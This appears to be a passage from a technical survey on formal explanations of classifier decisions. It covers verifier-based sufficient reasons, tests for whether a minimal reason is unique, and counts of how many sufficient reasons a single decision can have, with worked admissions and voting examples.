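*Explaining, Fast and Slow* reduces the network itself, using a method called *abstraction and refinement*. The method merges neurons that behave alike and gives the smaller network a range of outputs wide enough to include those of the original. Any set that is sufficient for the smaller network is therefore sufficient for the original too. If the check fails, the method tries the counterexample on the original network. If the counterexample holds there too, the feature being tested has to stay. Otherwise the merging was too coarse, so the method splits some neurons again and repeats the check. It ends with the same set as ordinary deletion.

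Boumazouza and colleagues replace most of the individual checks with one calculation. Their method, FAME, computes a linear bound on how close each rival class could come to overtaking the predicted one. If $b_i$ is the bound on rival $i$'s lead at the original input, and freeing pixel $j$ can add at most $c_{ij}$ to it, then the method can safely free a whole batch $A$ when

$$b_i + \sum_{j \in A} c_{ij} \le 0 \quad \text{for every rival class } i.$$

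With a single rival, sorting the pixels by $c_{ij}$ gives the largest batch, as in a linear model. With several rivals, finding the largest batch is NP-hard, so FAME chooses pixels greedily. In a single round, the greedy method took about a tenth of the time of an exact solver, and the resulting sets were at most about nine pixels larger on average. FAME then recomputes the bounds and looks for further batches.

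The times below are averages per explanation, before and after each improvement. The bound propagation averages are the published totals divided by the number of instances.

| Method | Model | Other features may | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound propagation | 6 layers of 12 neurons, 64 pixels | take any value | 19 s | 2 s |
| Bound propagation | 6 layers of 8 neurons, 784 pixels | take any value | 459 s | 126 s |
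| Abstraction and refinement | 7 layers of 200 neurons, 784 pixels | change by up to 0.01 | 208 s | 122 s |
| Abstraction and refinement | convolutional network, traffic signs | change by up to 0.01 | 23,504 s | 10,235 s |
| FAME, then an exact pass | convolutional network, digits | change by up to 0.05 | 57 s | 34 s |
| FAME, then an exact pass | convolutional network, traffic signs | change by up to 0.01 | 185 s | 138 s |
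| Sorting | linear model, 784 pixels | take any value | 68 s | 0.02 s |
| Integer program for abstentions | linear model, 784 pixels | take any value | 65 s | 0.17 s |

The rows come from different computers and networks, so they show orders of magnitude but can't be used to rank the methods. The third column matters most. The neural networks had fewer than a hundred neurons when pixels could take any value, and the guarantees for networks with more than a thousand covered only small changes. Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that verification is still limited for state-of-the-art models.

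The gains also depend on the size of the network. On a network with the same 784 input pixels and four layers of eight neurons, bound propagation raised the total time for 20 digits from 1,456 to 2,444 seconds. On the six-layer network in the table, it cut solver time from 9,152 seconds to 0.13, so almost all the remaining time went on the bounds and the constraints. Further speedups there will have to come from handling these faster, since a faster solver would save almost no time.

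FAME's sets are sufficient even without the exact pass, but they are minimal only relative to the bounds. A pixel may remain because the bounds are too loose to prove that it can be removed. An exact pass with VeriX+ reduced the average set for the convolutional digit network from 122 pixels to 114. For the traffic signs, it removed nothing and raised the time from 7 seconds to 138. With the bounds alone, FAME also handled a deeper photograph network that exact methods can't.

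The comparison with VeriX+ also shows how much the order matters on real images. VeriX+ alone returned sets of 160 pixels on average for the convolutional digit network, while FAME with the exact pass returned 114. On one of the four networks FAME did worse, returning 333 pixels to VeriX+'s 313. Both methods end with irreducible sets, from which no other pixel can be dropped.

Even a smallest reason can be too long to read. In *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, the smallest reasons for a linear model that separates threes from eights averaged 253 of the 784 pixels for decisions and 533 for abstentions. An older method that ensures only irreducibility averaged 361 and 573. The results for heart disease abstentions look wrong, because the supposedly smallest reasons average 6.84 features and the older method's average 6.61, which is impossible if both figures cover the same patients.

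Verifiers can also check the results of faster methods. For the digit network with 1,400 neurons, Bassan and colleagues could confirm only 25% of the sets from Anchors and 22% of the sufficient input subsets as sufficient for changes of up to 0.01. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, about 98% of both kinds survived deliberate attacks of up to 0.12 on another digit network. The networks differ, and a verifier that works with bounds may fail to confirm a set that is sufficient. Still, such a large gap suggests that attacks miss many counterexamples.

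### Networks that output their own sufficient sets

The self-explaining networks of Bassan and colleagues avoid the slow search for a reason afterwards. Their method, *sufficient subset training*, gives the network a second output with a number between 0 and 1 for every feature, and the explanation consists of the features that score at least 0.5. During training, each input goes through the network twice. The second time, the features in the explanation keep their values and the others change. Training minimizes

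$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}}.$$

The first term penalizes wrong predictions, the second penalizes a changed prediction on the second pass, and the third penalizes large explanations. Without the third term, the network could minimize the second by always selecting every feature. The weights $\lambda$ and $\xi$ control the balance between the terms. The kind of sufficiency the user wants determines how the unselected features change on the second pass.

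The main advantage is speed, because the explanation takes no more than an ordinary run of the network. For small changes chosen to flip the decision, the results on three collections of images were:

| | Digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pixels in the set | 1.4% | 13.0% | 0.46% |
| Sets that survived the attack | 99.3% | 90.4% | 80.9% |
| Time per explanation | about a millionth of a second | about a hundred-thousandth | about a ten-thousandth |
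| Change in accuracy | +0.15% | −1.96% | −4.7% |

Sufficient input subsets took 262 seconds per explanation on ImageNet, where 77.3% of its sets passed the sufficiency test. The trained network's advantage was largest for language. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, hiding every unselected word left the prediction unchanged for 95.9% of the trained network's sets, compared with 49.3% for sufficient input subsets. But the trained network kept 39% of the words, while sufficient input subsets kept about 13%, and larger sets pass more easily.

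By definition, a sufficient reason must be both sufficient and minimal, and this approach guarantees neither. Training only encourages sufficiency, and about one in five of the ImageNet sets were not sufficient. The size penalty applies to the average over many inputs, so a particular set may include features it doesn't need. When $\xi$ was close to 0, the network selected about half of the pixels, probably because the part that produces explanations had hardly changed from its random starting values.

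For a network small enough to check, a verifier could restore the guarantee by testing whether the network's own set is sufficient. If the set passes, the deletion algorithm can start from it and remove any unnecessary features. If it fails, the user has to add features until it passes, or start again from the full input.

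## Testing whether the minimal set is unique

The deletion algorithm returns one set, and its output doesn't show whether there are others. Uniqueness can mean that a person has only one sufficient reason, or that they have only one of the smallest size. Ines, who has every feature positive, has three sufficient reasons, but only one of the smallest size, {W, G}. Tom has a single reason, so it is unique in both senses. Rosa has five of equal size, so neither kind of uniqueness holds for her.

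Arenas and colleagues describe classifiers for which one extra feature changes whether the smallest sufficient reason is unique. The features form two blocks, and the classifier answers yes if every feature in at least one block is positive. A person with every feature positive has exactly two sufficient reasons, one for each block. If the blocks are the same size, the reasons tie for smallest, and if one block has an extra feature, the other block is the only smallest reason. They use a pair of these classifiers, one with equal blocks and one with unequal blocks, to prove that a query language cannot express "smallest" if it can compare sets only by whether one contains the other. Testing for ties therefore requires some way to count features, while testing whether there is only one sufficient reason does not.

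### Only one sufficient reason

The test for a single sufficient reason has three steps:

1. Change each feature in turn, leaving all the others alone, and note whether the decision flips.
2. Collect the features that flipped it.
3. Check whether the collected features form a sufficient set.

If they do, that set is the person's only sufficient reason. If they don't, the person has at least two.

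The proof starts from a theorem by Bassan and colleagues that a feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone can flip the decision. If changing feature $i$ alone can flip the decision, the other features together are not sufficient, and neither is any subset of them, so every sufficient reason must contain $i$. If changing $i$ alone never flips the decision, the other features together are sufficient. The deletion algorithm can then shrink them to a sufficient reason without $i$, so $i$ isn't necessary.

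Step 2 therefore collects exactly the set $N$ of necessary features, which are those that occur in every minimal sufficient reason. If $N$ is itself sufficient, a reason with any further feature would not be minimal, so $N$ is the only minimal sufficient reason. Conversely, if there is only one such reason, $N$ equals it and is therefore sufficient.

For the admissions classifier, the test takes four checks and then a fifth. The table includes Omar, who has work experience and nothing else in his favor:

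| Applicant | Change W | Change F | Change E | Change G | Necessary features | Worst case with only those fixed | Only one reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines (+ + + +), admitted | 0.6105 | 0.9732 | 0.9890 | 0.5642 | none | 0.0002, reject | no |
| Tom (− + + +), admitted | 0.9971 | 0.1438, flips | 0.2933, flips | 0.0060, flips | F, E, G | 0.6105, admit | yes |
| Rosa (− − − −), rejected | 0.0354 | 0.0016 | 0.0006 | 0.0426 | none | 0.9971, admit | no |
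| Omar (+ − − −), rejected | 0.0002 | 0.2552 | 0.1218 | 0.9057, flips | G | 0.5642, admit | no |

The fifth check matters in Omar's case because his poor grades are necessary for his rejection but don't guarantee it. The classifier admits an applicant with poor grades who has everything else.

When the answer is no, we can show it by running the deletion algorithm twice to find two different reasons. The first run ends at a reason that must contain some feature outside $N$. The second run starts from all the features except that one, so it ends at a different reason. For Ines, the first run might give {W, G}. If we then leave out W, the second gives {F, E, G}.

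Running the deletion algorithm in a few random orders proves that there are several reasons if two runs return different ones, but it can't replace the test because the runs may agree even when other reasons exist. For Ines, half of all orders lead to {W, G} and a quarter lead to each of her two other reasons, so two random orders agree with probability 3/8.

### What the test costs

The first four checks in the table are ordinary runs of the classifier. Only the last one, whether $N$ is sufficient, requires searching through the values of several features at once.

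| Model | Finding the necessary features | Checking whether they are sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | a few runs per feature | one pass over the leaves |
| Linear model | a few runs per feature | one pass over the features |
| Neural network, features with finitely many values | one run per alternative value | one NP-complete search for a counterexample |
| Neural network, continuous features | one NP-complete search per feature | one NP-complete search for a counterexample |

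For a network that reads 784 black or white pixels, the test takes 784 ordinary runs of the network and one verifier query, while the deletion algorithm takes 784 verifier queries. It therefore makes sense to run the test before looking for a reason. If the minimal reason is unique, the test has already found it. That reason is also the smallest, so the much harder search for a smallest one is unnecessary.

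For a linear model, we can compare each feature's gap with the person's margin over the threshold. Ines's log-odds are 5.83 above the threshold and her largest gap is 5.57, so freeing any one feature could not flip her decision. Tom's are only 0.45 above it, and F, E and G each have a larger gap than that. The minimal reason is unique if the features that cannot flip the decision individually also cannot flip it together. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), which explains image classifiers, extends this calculation to linear models with more than two classes by keeping a separate margin over each rival class. A feature is then necessary if freeing it can reduce at least one of these margins to zero.

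Audemard and colleagues proved that necessary features are easy to find in a decision tree, and their proof suggests another way to run the test. For each path to the opposite decision, we list the person's features that block it, and then discard any list that contains another. The person has only one sufficient reason exactly when every remaining list has a single feature. Tom's five paths give {G}, {F}, {E}, {W, F, G} and {W, E, G}. The last two contain shorter lists, so only single features remain and Tom has one sufficient reason. Ines has more than one, because each of her five lists has at least two features. In the orchid example, a plant with all four features has the lists {sympodial}, {fragrant, one or two leaves} and {fragrant, large flowers}. The sympodial habit is necessary, but the plant has two sufficient reasons. One combines the habit with fragrant flowers, and the other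 combines it with one or two leaves and large flowers.

Darwiche and Hirth start with a classifier compiled into a particular kind of logical circuit. From this they build a second circuit that represents all the sufficient reasons for the prediction about a person, even if there are exponentially many. Building it takes time proportional to the size of the first circuit. Finding the necessary features and checking whether they are sufficient then takes time proportional to the size of the second circuit times the number of features.

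If a feature has more than two values, we have to try every alternative, and the feature is necessary if at least one of them flips the decision. Suppose the college recorded grades as letters, counted C or better as good, and gave Tom a B. Raising the B to an A changes nothing, but he loses his place if it drops to a D, so his grades are still necessary. The proof of the test holds for any number of values. For a continuous feature, a tree has finitely many thresholds, so we only need to try values on either side of each one. For a linear model, we only need to try both ends of the feature's range. For a network, Bassan and colleagues note that deciding whether even one continuous feature is necessary becomes NP-complete.

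### Only one smallest reason

To test whether a smallest reason is unique, Audemard and colleagues find one with a MaxSAT solver, add a condition that forbids it and another that requires the same size, and run the solver again. If the solver finds no solution, the smallest reason is unique.

For Ines, the solver first returns {W, G}. We then require exactly two fixed features and add the condition $\lnot W \lor \lnot G$, which forbids fixing both W and G. Five other pairs remain, and each of them fails to touch one of her five contrastive sets. For example, {W, F} misses {E, G}. The solver therefore reports that no solution exists, and {W, G} is her only smallest reason. Rosa's conditions are

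$$(W \lor G)\land(W \lor F \lor E)\land(F \lor E \lor G).$$

If the solver returns {W, G} first, we forbid that pair and run it again. It then finds {W, F}, which is the same size, so her smallest sufficient reason is not unique. We don't need to check separately that {W, F} is irreducible, because the first run already showed that no smaller set is sufficient.

The task is hard in the worst case, but the solver was usually fast when Audemard and colleagues tried it on decision trees for 90 datasets. They searched for reasons one at a time, excluding each one they found, until none was left or they had found 10,000. Among the searches that finished, the median time was over a second for only two datasets. A test for uniqueness can stop after excluding the first reason and searching once more.

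It is easier to check a claim that a particular set is the only smallest reason. We first confirm that the set is sufficient, then use the solver to check whether any other sufficient set has the same number of features or fewer. If none does, the set is the only smallest reason. Arenas and colleagues prove that any fixed query in their newer language, which can compare the sizes of sets, takes a fixed number of solver calls on decision trees, however large the tree is.

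For a linear model, sorting the gaps is enough to test uniqueness. Replacing the smallest of the $k$ largest gaps with the next one in the list gives the best competing set of $k$ features. If that set isn't sufficient, the original is the only sufficient set of its size. Ines's competing set is {G, F}, whose gaps add up to 7.80, short of the 8.68 she needs, so her original set is the only sufficient one of its size. Rosa's competing set still guarantees the rejection, so she has more than one sufficient set of that size.

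For a network, the program that collects contrastive sets has to keep going after it finds a smallest reason, to test whether there is another. In the earlier run for Ines, it found {W, G} after collecting four contrastive sets. If we forbid that pair and continue the search, the program has to check {F, E}, which also shares a feature with each of the four sets. The check finds a counterexample, an applicant with F and E but neither W nor G, which adds {W, G} to the list of contrastive sets. Now no other pair shares a feature with every set on the list, so {W, G} is her only smallest reason.

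### When a decision has a "because"

Darwiche and Hirth propose that one may say a classifier made a decision "because" of certain characteristics only if they are the person's sole sufficient reason. Their examples use their own admissions classifier, which requires an exam pass and at least one of good grades, work experience or an earlier application.

Susan is a first-time applicant who passed the exam and has good grades but no work experience. Changing either her exam result or her grades would flip the decision, and the two together guarantee admission. The college can therefore tell her that she got in because she passed the exam and has good grades. Greg also passed the exam and has good grades, but he has work experience and has applied before. Only his exam result is necessary, and it isn't enough without one of the other three facts. He has three sufficient reasons, so under the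 rule the college can't use "because" to explain his admission.

It can still give him a conditional one. Darwiche and Hirth allow the statement that a decision would stand *even if* some characteristics were different, *because* of others, as long as those others would be the only sufficient reason after the change. For example, Ines would have got in even without work experience, because she is a first-time applicant who passed the exam and has good grades. This meets the condition because without work experience she would have the same profile as Tom, and that is his only sufficient reason.

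The rule is stricter than everyday speech in two ways. First, people often mention one necessary factor and take the rest for granted. "Tom got in because he passed the exam" sounds true, since he would have been rejected if he had failed, but it breaks the rule by leaving out his grades and his status as a first-time applicant. Second, people also say "because" when each of several factors was enough on its own. If someone missed the deadline and failed the exam, few would call it false to say that the college rejected her because she missed the deadline, though some would add that it wasn't the only reason.

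Darwiche and Hirth use "because" more loosely elsewhere in the same paper. In an earlier version of the example, Greg has poor grades and therefore two sufficient reasons. They write that he was admitted because he passed the exam and met one of two further requirements. That statement isn't misleading, since it covers both reasons, but their definition allows only a plain list of characteristics after "because".

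The main argument for the rule is that people draw conclusions from the word. If the college told Ines that she got in because of her work experience and good grades, she would probably conclude that losing either would have led to a rejection, which is false. When there is only one sufficient reason, this conclusion is correct for every characteristic in it. The rule also prevents an organization from choosing the most presentable of several reasons. In another example, a classifier admits applicants with good grades if they also passed the exam, are male or come from a rich hometown. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. Telling her that she got in because of her grades and exam result would hide that her hometown could have made up for failing the exam.

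The rule is therefore too strict as an account of what "because" means, but it is a sensible convention for a letter explaining a decision, whose reader can't easily ask what else would have been enough. It is also easy to follow, because the college can write "one reason" instead, as Darwiche and Hirth do when a decision has several.

They call a sole sufficient reason the *necessary reason* for the decision. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that Darwiche and Ji gave the term another meaning in 2022, using "necessary reasons" for irreducible contrastive sets. Tom has one necessary reason in the older sense, {F, E, G}, and three in the newer one, {F}, {E} and {G}.

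### Rules that guarantee a single reason

For some classifiers, every decision of a certain type has a unique minimal sufficient reason. Suppose a loan program approves an application exactly when it meets every condition on a list, and each condition concerns a different two-valued feature. The complete list is then the only minimal sufficient reason for any approval. Every approval passes the test because changing any listed feature flips the decision, and the listed features together are sufficient.

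The guarantee doesn't cover rejections by the same program. Each failed condition is enough for a rejection, so an applicant who fails three has three sufficient reasons of one feature each. A rejection has a unique reason only if the applicant fails exactly one condition. If a program instead approves anyone who meets at least one condition, every rejection has a unique reason, but an approval's reason is unique only if the applicant meets exactly one condition.

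A few classifiers, besides those whose output never changes, have only one minimal sufficient reason for each individual. For example, if the output depends on whether the number of positive features is odd or even, changing any one feature flips it, so each individual's only sufficient reason is the full set of features. Minimal global sufficient sets, which must work for every individual at once, are unique for any classifier.

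### Why the test fails for δ-sufficient sets

The test for a single reason works because the full set of features is sufficient and adding features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient. Both facts still hold if the other features must satisfy constraints or stay within a small region, so the test still works. For example, if everyone with good grades has passed the exam, the test collects only F and G for Tom and correctly returns {F, G} as his only reason.

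The first fact may not hold for texts and graphs. Weinbauer and colleagues show that the highest probability any explanation can reach for such an input may be below 1. If δ is above that maximum, the input has no δ-sufficient set, so there is no minimal set to test for uniqueness.

The second fact does not hold for δ-sufficient sets, even when the input is a fixed list of features. At δ = 0.7, with all profiles equally common, Tom has three minimal sets: {F, E}, {F, G} and {E, G}. But freeing any one of F, E and G while the other three features stay fixed takes him below the threshold. The test therefore collects all three and, because they are sufficient together, returns {F, E, G} as the only minimal set. This result is wrong because a smaller set without F can be sufficient even when {W, E, G} is not, as {E, G} is here.

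If the classifier is monotone and the features are drawn independently, discarding the negative values and running the test only on the positive ones repairs it for an admitted applicant. The same fix works for finding a minimal δ-sufficient set. For Tom, the test then starts from {F, E, G}. Freeing any one of the three leaves a probability of 0.75, so none is necessary at δ = 0.7. The empty set reaches only 0.375, so the repaired test correctly shows that there are several minimal sets. At δ = 0.8, all three features are necessary and {F, E, G} is the only minimal set.

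The checks can also be harder. Bassan and colleagues show that computing the exact share of completions that keep the decision is easy for a decision tree but #P-complete for linear models and networks. Most computer scientists believe that #P, a class of counting problems, is harder than NP. For a linear model, one pass over the features is enough to check whether a set guarantees the decision, but no efficient method is known for computing exactly how often an insufficient set keeps it.

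## Decisions known to have several minimal sets

Ten of the sixteen profiles in the admissions example have only one sufficient reason. Ines, whose features are all positive, has three, but only {W, G} is smallest. The other five profiles are rejected and have two to five reasons each, all tied for smallest. Ties arise when features can substitute for one another, when the individual's score is well past the threshold, and when a model has several ways to reach the same class. In models trained on real data, the same causes can give a single decision billions of reasons.

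### Where ties come from

The classifier rejects ten profiles. The college admits at log-odds of 0 or above, so the second column gives each applicant's distance from the threshold:

| Profile (W F E G) | Log-odds | Sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|
| − − − − (Rosa) | −8.68 | {W, F}, {W, E}, {W, G}, {F, G}, {E, G} |
| − − + − | −7.35 | {W, F}, {W, G}, {F, G} |
| − + − − | −6.45 | {W, E}, {W, G}, {E, G} |
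| − + + − | −5.12 | {W, G} |
| + − − − (Omar) | −3.30 | {F, G}, {E, G} |
| − − − + | −3.11 | {W, F}, {W, E} |
| + − + − | −1.97 | {F, G} |
| − − + + | −1.78 | {W, F} |
| + + − − | −1.07 | {E, G} |
| − + − + | −0.88 | {W, E} |

E can replace F in Rosa's reasons {W, F} and {F, G}, giving {W, E} and {E, G}, even though F carries more weight. A set of negative values guarantees her rejection if its log-odds gaps total more than 5.83. W contributes 5.38, so the other feature must add more than 0.45, and both F (2.23) and E (1.33) do. W and G are interchangeable in the same way. Ties therefore don't require equal weights, and these ties would remain after a small change in the weights.

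*On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2023) gives an example from the adult census data. The model adds up the scores of three small trees and predicts an income below $50,000 if the total is negative. For a separated salesman with a bachelor's degree who works at most 40 hours a week, the total is −0.4073. Holding his education and working hours fixed keeps the total at −0.0010 or lower, so these two features are sufficient. His education and marital status are also sufficient. Education is necessary, and adding either working hours or marital status makes it sufficient.

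Applicants further from the threshold tend to have more reasons because some of their unfavorable values can vary without changing the outcome. The four applicants closest to the threshold have one reason each, and Rosa, who is furthest from it, has five. But the applicant with the profile − + + − is further from admission than Omar and has only one reason, because she has just two negative values and both are needed to guarantee the outcome.

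Too much distance from the threshold can even reduce the number of reasons. If the college raised its threshold to a probability of 0.65, it would admit only applicants with both work experience and good grades. Rosa would be further from admission, but she would have two reasons, {W} and {G}, instead of five. One feature would be enough to guarantee her rejection, and there are fewer single features than pairs.

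When a classifier can reach the same class by separate routes, the resulting reasons may have little in common. In the simplest case, from Cooper and Amgoud, a classifier outputs yes if either of two features is positive. If both are positive, there are two reasons, each consisting of one feature. Ines's three reasons are the three rules for admission, all of which she satisfies. Reasons from different routes tie for smallest only if they have the same length, as in Arenas and colleagues' classifier when its two blocks of features are equal in size.

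Lowering δ can create ties as well, as it did for Tom, but the rest of the evidence here concerns exact reasons.

### Majority vote

Suppose that $n$ people vote yes or no, with $n$ odd, and the classifier returns the majority's answer. If everyone votes yes, any group of $(n+1)/2$ voters guarantees the result and no smaller group does. Every bare majority is then a smallest sufficient reason, and there are

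$$\binom{n}{(n+1)/2}$$

of them. This gives 3 reasons for three voters, 10 for five and 352,716 for twenty-one. With three or more voters, no single voter is necessary.

The number depends heavily on the size of the majority. With 21 voters, eleven yes votes are enough, so somebody explaining a yes has to choose eleven of the people who voted that way:

| Yes votes out of 21 | Smallest sufficient reasons |
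|---|---|
| 11 | 1 |
| 12 | 12 |
| 13 | 78 |
| 15 | 1,365 |
| 18 | 31,824 |
| 21 | 352,716 |

When exactly eleven of the 21 people vote yes under majority rule, every yes vote is necessary, so the reason is unique. With twelve yes votes, any one of them can be dropped, so there are twelve reasons. When all 21 people vote yes, a rule that requires only one yes vote gives 21 reasons, and a rule that requires unanimity gives one. The number of reasons is largest when the rule requires about half of the votes.

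Bassan and colleagues use nearly the same classifier to show how bad the worst case can be. Theirs answers yes if at least $n/2$ features, rounded down, are positive. For an odd number of features this lowers the bar by one vote but leaves the number of smallest reasons unchanged. By Stirling's approximation for factorials, that number is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\frac{2^n}{\sqrt{n}},$$

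which comes to about 365,000 for 21 features. Each extra feature nearly doubles it.

For any classifier with $n$ features, a single prediction has at most as many minimal sufficient reasons as there are feature subsets of size $n/2$, rounded down. This is because no minimal sufficient reason contains another, and Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928 that the limit holds for any collection of subsets with this property. A majority vote can reach the limit. Readers can also use the limit to check whether a published count is plausible for the number of features.

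### A congressman's voting record

Shih and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier to tell Republican members of the US House of Representatives from Democrats by their votes on 16 key issues. It was right 91.0% of the time. For one Republican who had voted on all 16 issues, the classifier's correct decision had 30 sufficient reasons.

The two smallest reasons have nine votes each. One consists of his yes votes on freezing physicians' fees, aid to El Salvador, the right to sue under the Superfund law, and crime, and his no votes on the budget resolution, an anti-satellite test ban, aid to the Nicaraguan Contras, the MX missile, and duty-free exports. The other replaces the anti-satellite vote with his yes vote on religious groups in schools. Either set guarantees the classification, whatever he did on the other seven issues.

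Like the admissions classifier, this model is linear in log-odds, so each vote moves the score by a fixed amount. Party members tend to vote together on many issues, so several votes provide similar evidence and one can often replace another. Even so, 30 reasons is far below the maximum of 12,870 for 16 features.

Shih and colleagues also report a total of 506 reasons "for all decisions made by this classifier", with lengths from 9 to 13 votes. Every possible voting record has at least one reason, but these 506 can't cover all 65,536 records. A reason of nine votes applies to 2⁷ = 128 records, and each additional vote halves that number, so together the 506 reasons apply to at most 29,080 records. The total may refer only to records in the dataset.

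### Decision trees with billions of reasons

Audemard and colleagues ran a much larger study of ordinary decision trees, using 90 standard datasets. They divided each dataset into ten parts. For each part, they trained a tree on the other nine and explained its decisions for up to 100 randomly chosen individuals from the part left out, so each dataset supplied up to 1,000 decisions. The features in their counts are the yes-or-no tests in the tree, such as whether a person is over 30.

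| Dataset | Tests used as features (average) | Reasons, median | Reasons, largest number | Smallest reasons, median | Smallest reasons, largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| compas (reoffending) | 46 | 16 | 444 | 2 | 21 |
| contraceptive | 89 | 20.5 | 4,272 | 2 | 48 |
| recidivism | 148 | 10,387 | 9,734,080 | 2 | 144 |
| spambase (email) | 265 | 15,712 | 2.5 billion | 4 | 384 |
| handwritten 3s and 8s | 251 | 14,849,376 | 16.9 trillion | 32 | 3,072 |
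| lending loan | 1,131 | 459 trillion | 9.4 × 10³⁰ | 3 | 192 |

In every row, the median number of smallest reasons is at least two, so at least half of the decisions had no unique smallest reason. But the number of smallest reasons is much lower than the total number of reasons. For example, a typical recidivism decision has more than ten thousand reasons, and only two of them are the smallest.

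Audemard and colleagues also show a handwritten digit whose classification has 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons. The two they print differ in many pixels. A reader who sees only one reason would learn little about the others.

The number of reasons can grow this large because the options for each choice of feature multiply. In the median recidivism case, six features are necessary, 60 are relevant, and a reason contains 14. The remaining features in a reason, roughly eight, therefore come from about 54 candidates, many of which can replace one another. If each choice were between two features and independent of the rest, 39 choices would give 550 billion reasons.

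The paper constructs a small tree in which this happens. The tree has a main path of tests. A positive answer leads to the next test on the path, while a negative answer leads to a single side test that settles the decision. For an individual with every feature positive, holding either the feature on the main path or the one in the side test is enough at each step. With 21 features, the tree has only 43 nodes, but the individual has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 smallest reasons of eleven features each. For $n$ features, the number is $2^{(n-1)/2}$. (The proposition itself prints a different exponent, √(n − 1), but this is the number that the proof establishes.)

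A balanced tree that tests a different feature at every node can do even worse. Let $r_d$ be the number of reasons in a tree with $d$ levels, for an individual whose values would lead to the same class in every part of the tree. In a tree with one more level, a reason can include the top feature and a reason for the half that the individual enters. This gives $r_d$ possibilities. Or it can leave the top feature free and include a reason for each half, which gives $r_d^2$ more. So

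$$r_{d+1} = r_d(r_d + 1), \qquad r_1 = 1.$$

The sequence is 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. A single decision by a tree with six levels and 63 features can therefore have more than three million minimal sufficient reasons.

Audemard and colleagues state their lower bound for every input, but their argument works only if both halves of the tree give the input the same class. The three-feature switch that Huang and Marques-Silva used against SHAP is a two-level tree of this kind. The input (1, 1, 1) has two reasons, as the formula predicts, but (1, 0, 1) has only one.

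### Listing the reasons

To test whether a smallest reason is unique, a program finds one, forbids it, and searches once more. To list all the smallest reasons, it keeps searching, and after each new reason it adds a condition, called a *blocking clause*, that forbids that reason. For Rosa, the first five searches find her five pairs. The sixth finds no other reason of the same size, so the list is complete.

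Yu and colleagues list reasons of every size with an algorithm that collects contrastive sets at the same time. In each round it proposes some features to change. The proposal has to share a feature with every reason found so far, and it must not contain a known contrastive set. If changing the proposed features can flip the decision, the proposal is a new irreducible contrastive set. Otherwise the remaining features are sufficient, and the deletion algorithm reduces them to a new reason. One possible run for Ines goes like this:

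| Round | Features to change | Can the decision flip? | What the program records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | no | sufficient reason {F, E, G} |
| 2 | F | no | sufficient reason {W, G} |
| 3 | G | no | sufficient reason {W, F, E} |
| 4 to 8 | {W, F}, {W, E}, {W, G}, {F, G} and {E, G} in turn | yes | each as a contrastive set |

After round 8, no proposal meets both conditions, and the program stops. Every round adds one set to one of the two lists, so a complete run takes as many rounds as there are reasons and contrastive sets combined.

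One could also propose sufficient reasons and collect contrastive sets as by-products. Yu and colleagues chose to collect the sufficient reasons as by-products instead, because by-products tend to appear first, as Ines's three reasons do. A run that stops early then still yields many reasons, though their number is only a lower bound on the total. Audemard and colleagues reached their limit of 10,000 smallest reasons for 24 decisions across three datasets, so that count is also only a lower bound.

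### Counting without listing

Listing the digit's 482 billion reasons at a thousand per second would take about fifteen years. Audemard and colleagues instead used *model counting*, which finds the number of solutions to a logical formula without listing them.

Their formula has exactly one solution for each sufficient reason. In effect, it imposes two requirements on the features we hold fixed. First, they must include at least one feature from every contrastive set, which makes them sufficient. Second, each must be the only fixed feature in some contrastive set, since otherwise we could drop it. For Ines, {W, F, G} meets the first requirement but not the second, because every contrastive set that contains F also contains W or G.

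A program called D4 then turns the formula into a circuit of "and" and "or" gates. The alternatives at each "or" gate exclude one another, so the program can add their counts. The parts of each "and" gate share no variables, so it can multiply their counts. It can therefore compute the total in one pass through the circuit.

Suppose a scholarship requires students to satisfy 25 copies of the admissions rule, each with its own four features. A student with all 100 features positive has three reasons for each copy and therefore 3²⁵, or about 847 billion, reasons for the award. A complete list would need an entry for each reason, but a circuit can represent them all with only 25 small parts and a multiplication.

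The method's median time per decision was at most one second for 87 of the 90 datasets. For the other three, D4 reached its 100-second limit on between 15% and 34% of the decisions. The circuit can be exponentially larger than the tree.

Shih and colleagues found the congressman's 30 reasons with a *decision diagram*, a graph that tests the features in a fixed order and merges identical branches. Their algorithm takes one feature at a time and separates the reasons that omit it from those that include it. For Ines, we can start with W. A reason without W must guarantee admission whether W is positive or negative, and only {F, E, G} does. When W is positive, either G alone or F and E together will guarantee admission, so the reasons with W are {W, G} and {W, F, E}.

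The result is another diagram, from which a program can read off the reasons. Leaving out values that the individual doesn't have keeps it small. On the voting data, the diagrams for single individuals averaged 139 nodes, compared with 2,144 for a diagram of the reasons for everyone. However, one first has to turn the classifier into a decision diagram, which Shih and colleagues prove is NP-hard even for naive Bayes.

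A diagram that covers everyone is still useful if a program can search it without listing every reason it contains. Liem and Dubslaff (2026), in *Implicit Computation of Filtered Prime Implicants*, add two variables for each feature. One records whether a reason includes the feature, and the other the value it requires. Earlier programs listed all the reasons and then removed the unwanted ones, which restricted them to small problems. Liem and Dubslaff filter the reasons inside the diagram instead. For Ines and Tom, one filter keeps the reasons that apply to at least one of them, which are all three reasons for admission. Another keeps those that apply to both, which leaves only {F, E, G}.

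### How much the large counts mean

The datasets in the decision-tree table aren't typical. They come from the twelve, out of 90, that Audemard and colleagues chose to report, mostly because they had many individuals or features. Decisions in the other 78 may have far fewer reasons.

The trees were also larger than a careful analyst would normally use. Audemard and colleagues didn't limit their depth or prune them, so the trees could keep growing to fit individual cases. The recidivism trees averaged 13,829 nodes and were right only 63% of the time. Pruning them would probably remove many reasons. But size can't be the whole explanation. The trees for 3s and 8s were the smallest of the twelve, averaging 507 nodes and 96% accuracy, and they still had a median of nearly 15 million reasons.

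Using tests as features inflates the counts in another way. Suppose a tree admits everyone who scores above 70, and everyone with work experience who scores above 60. An experienced applicant who scores 85 has two reasons when the features are tests: "above 70" and "above 60 with work experience". She has only one when the features are the original columns, her score, because an 85 guarantees admission by itself.

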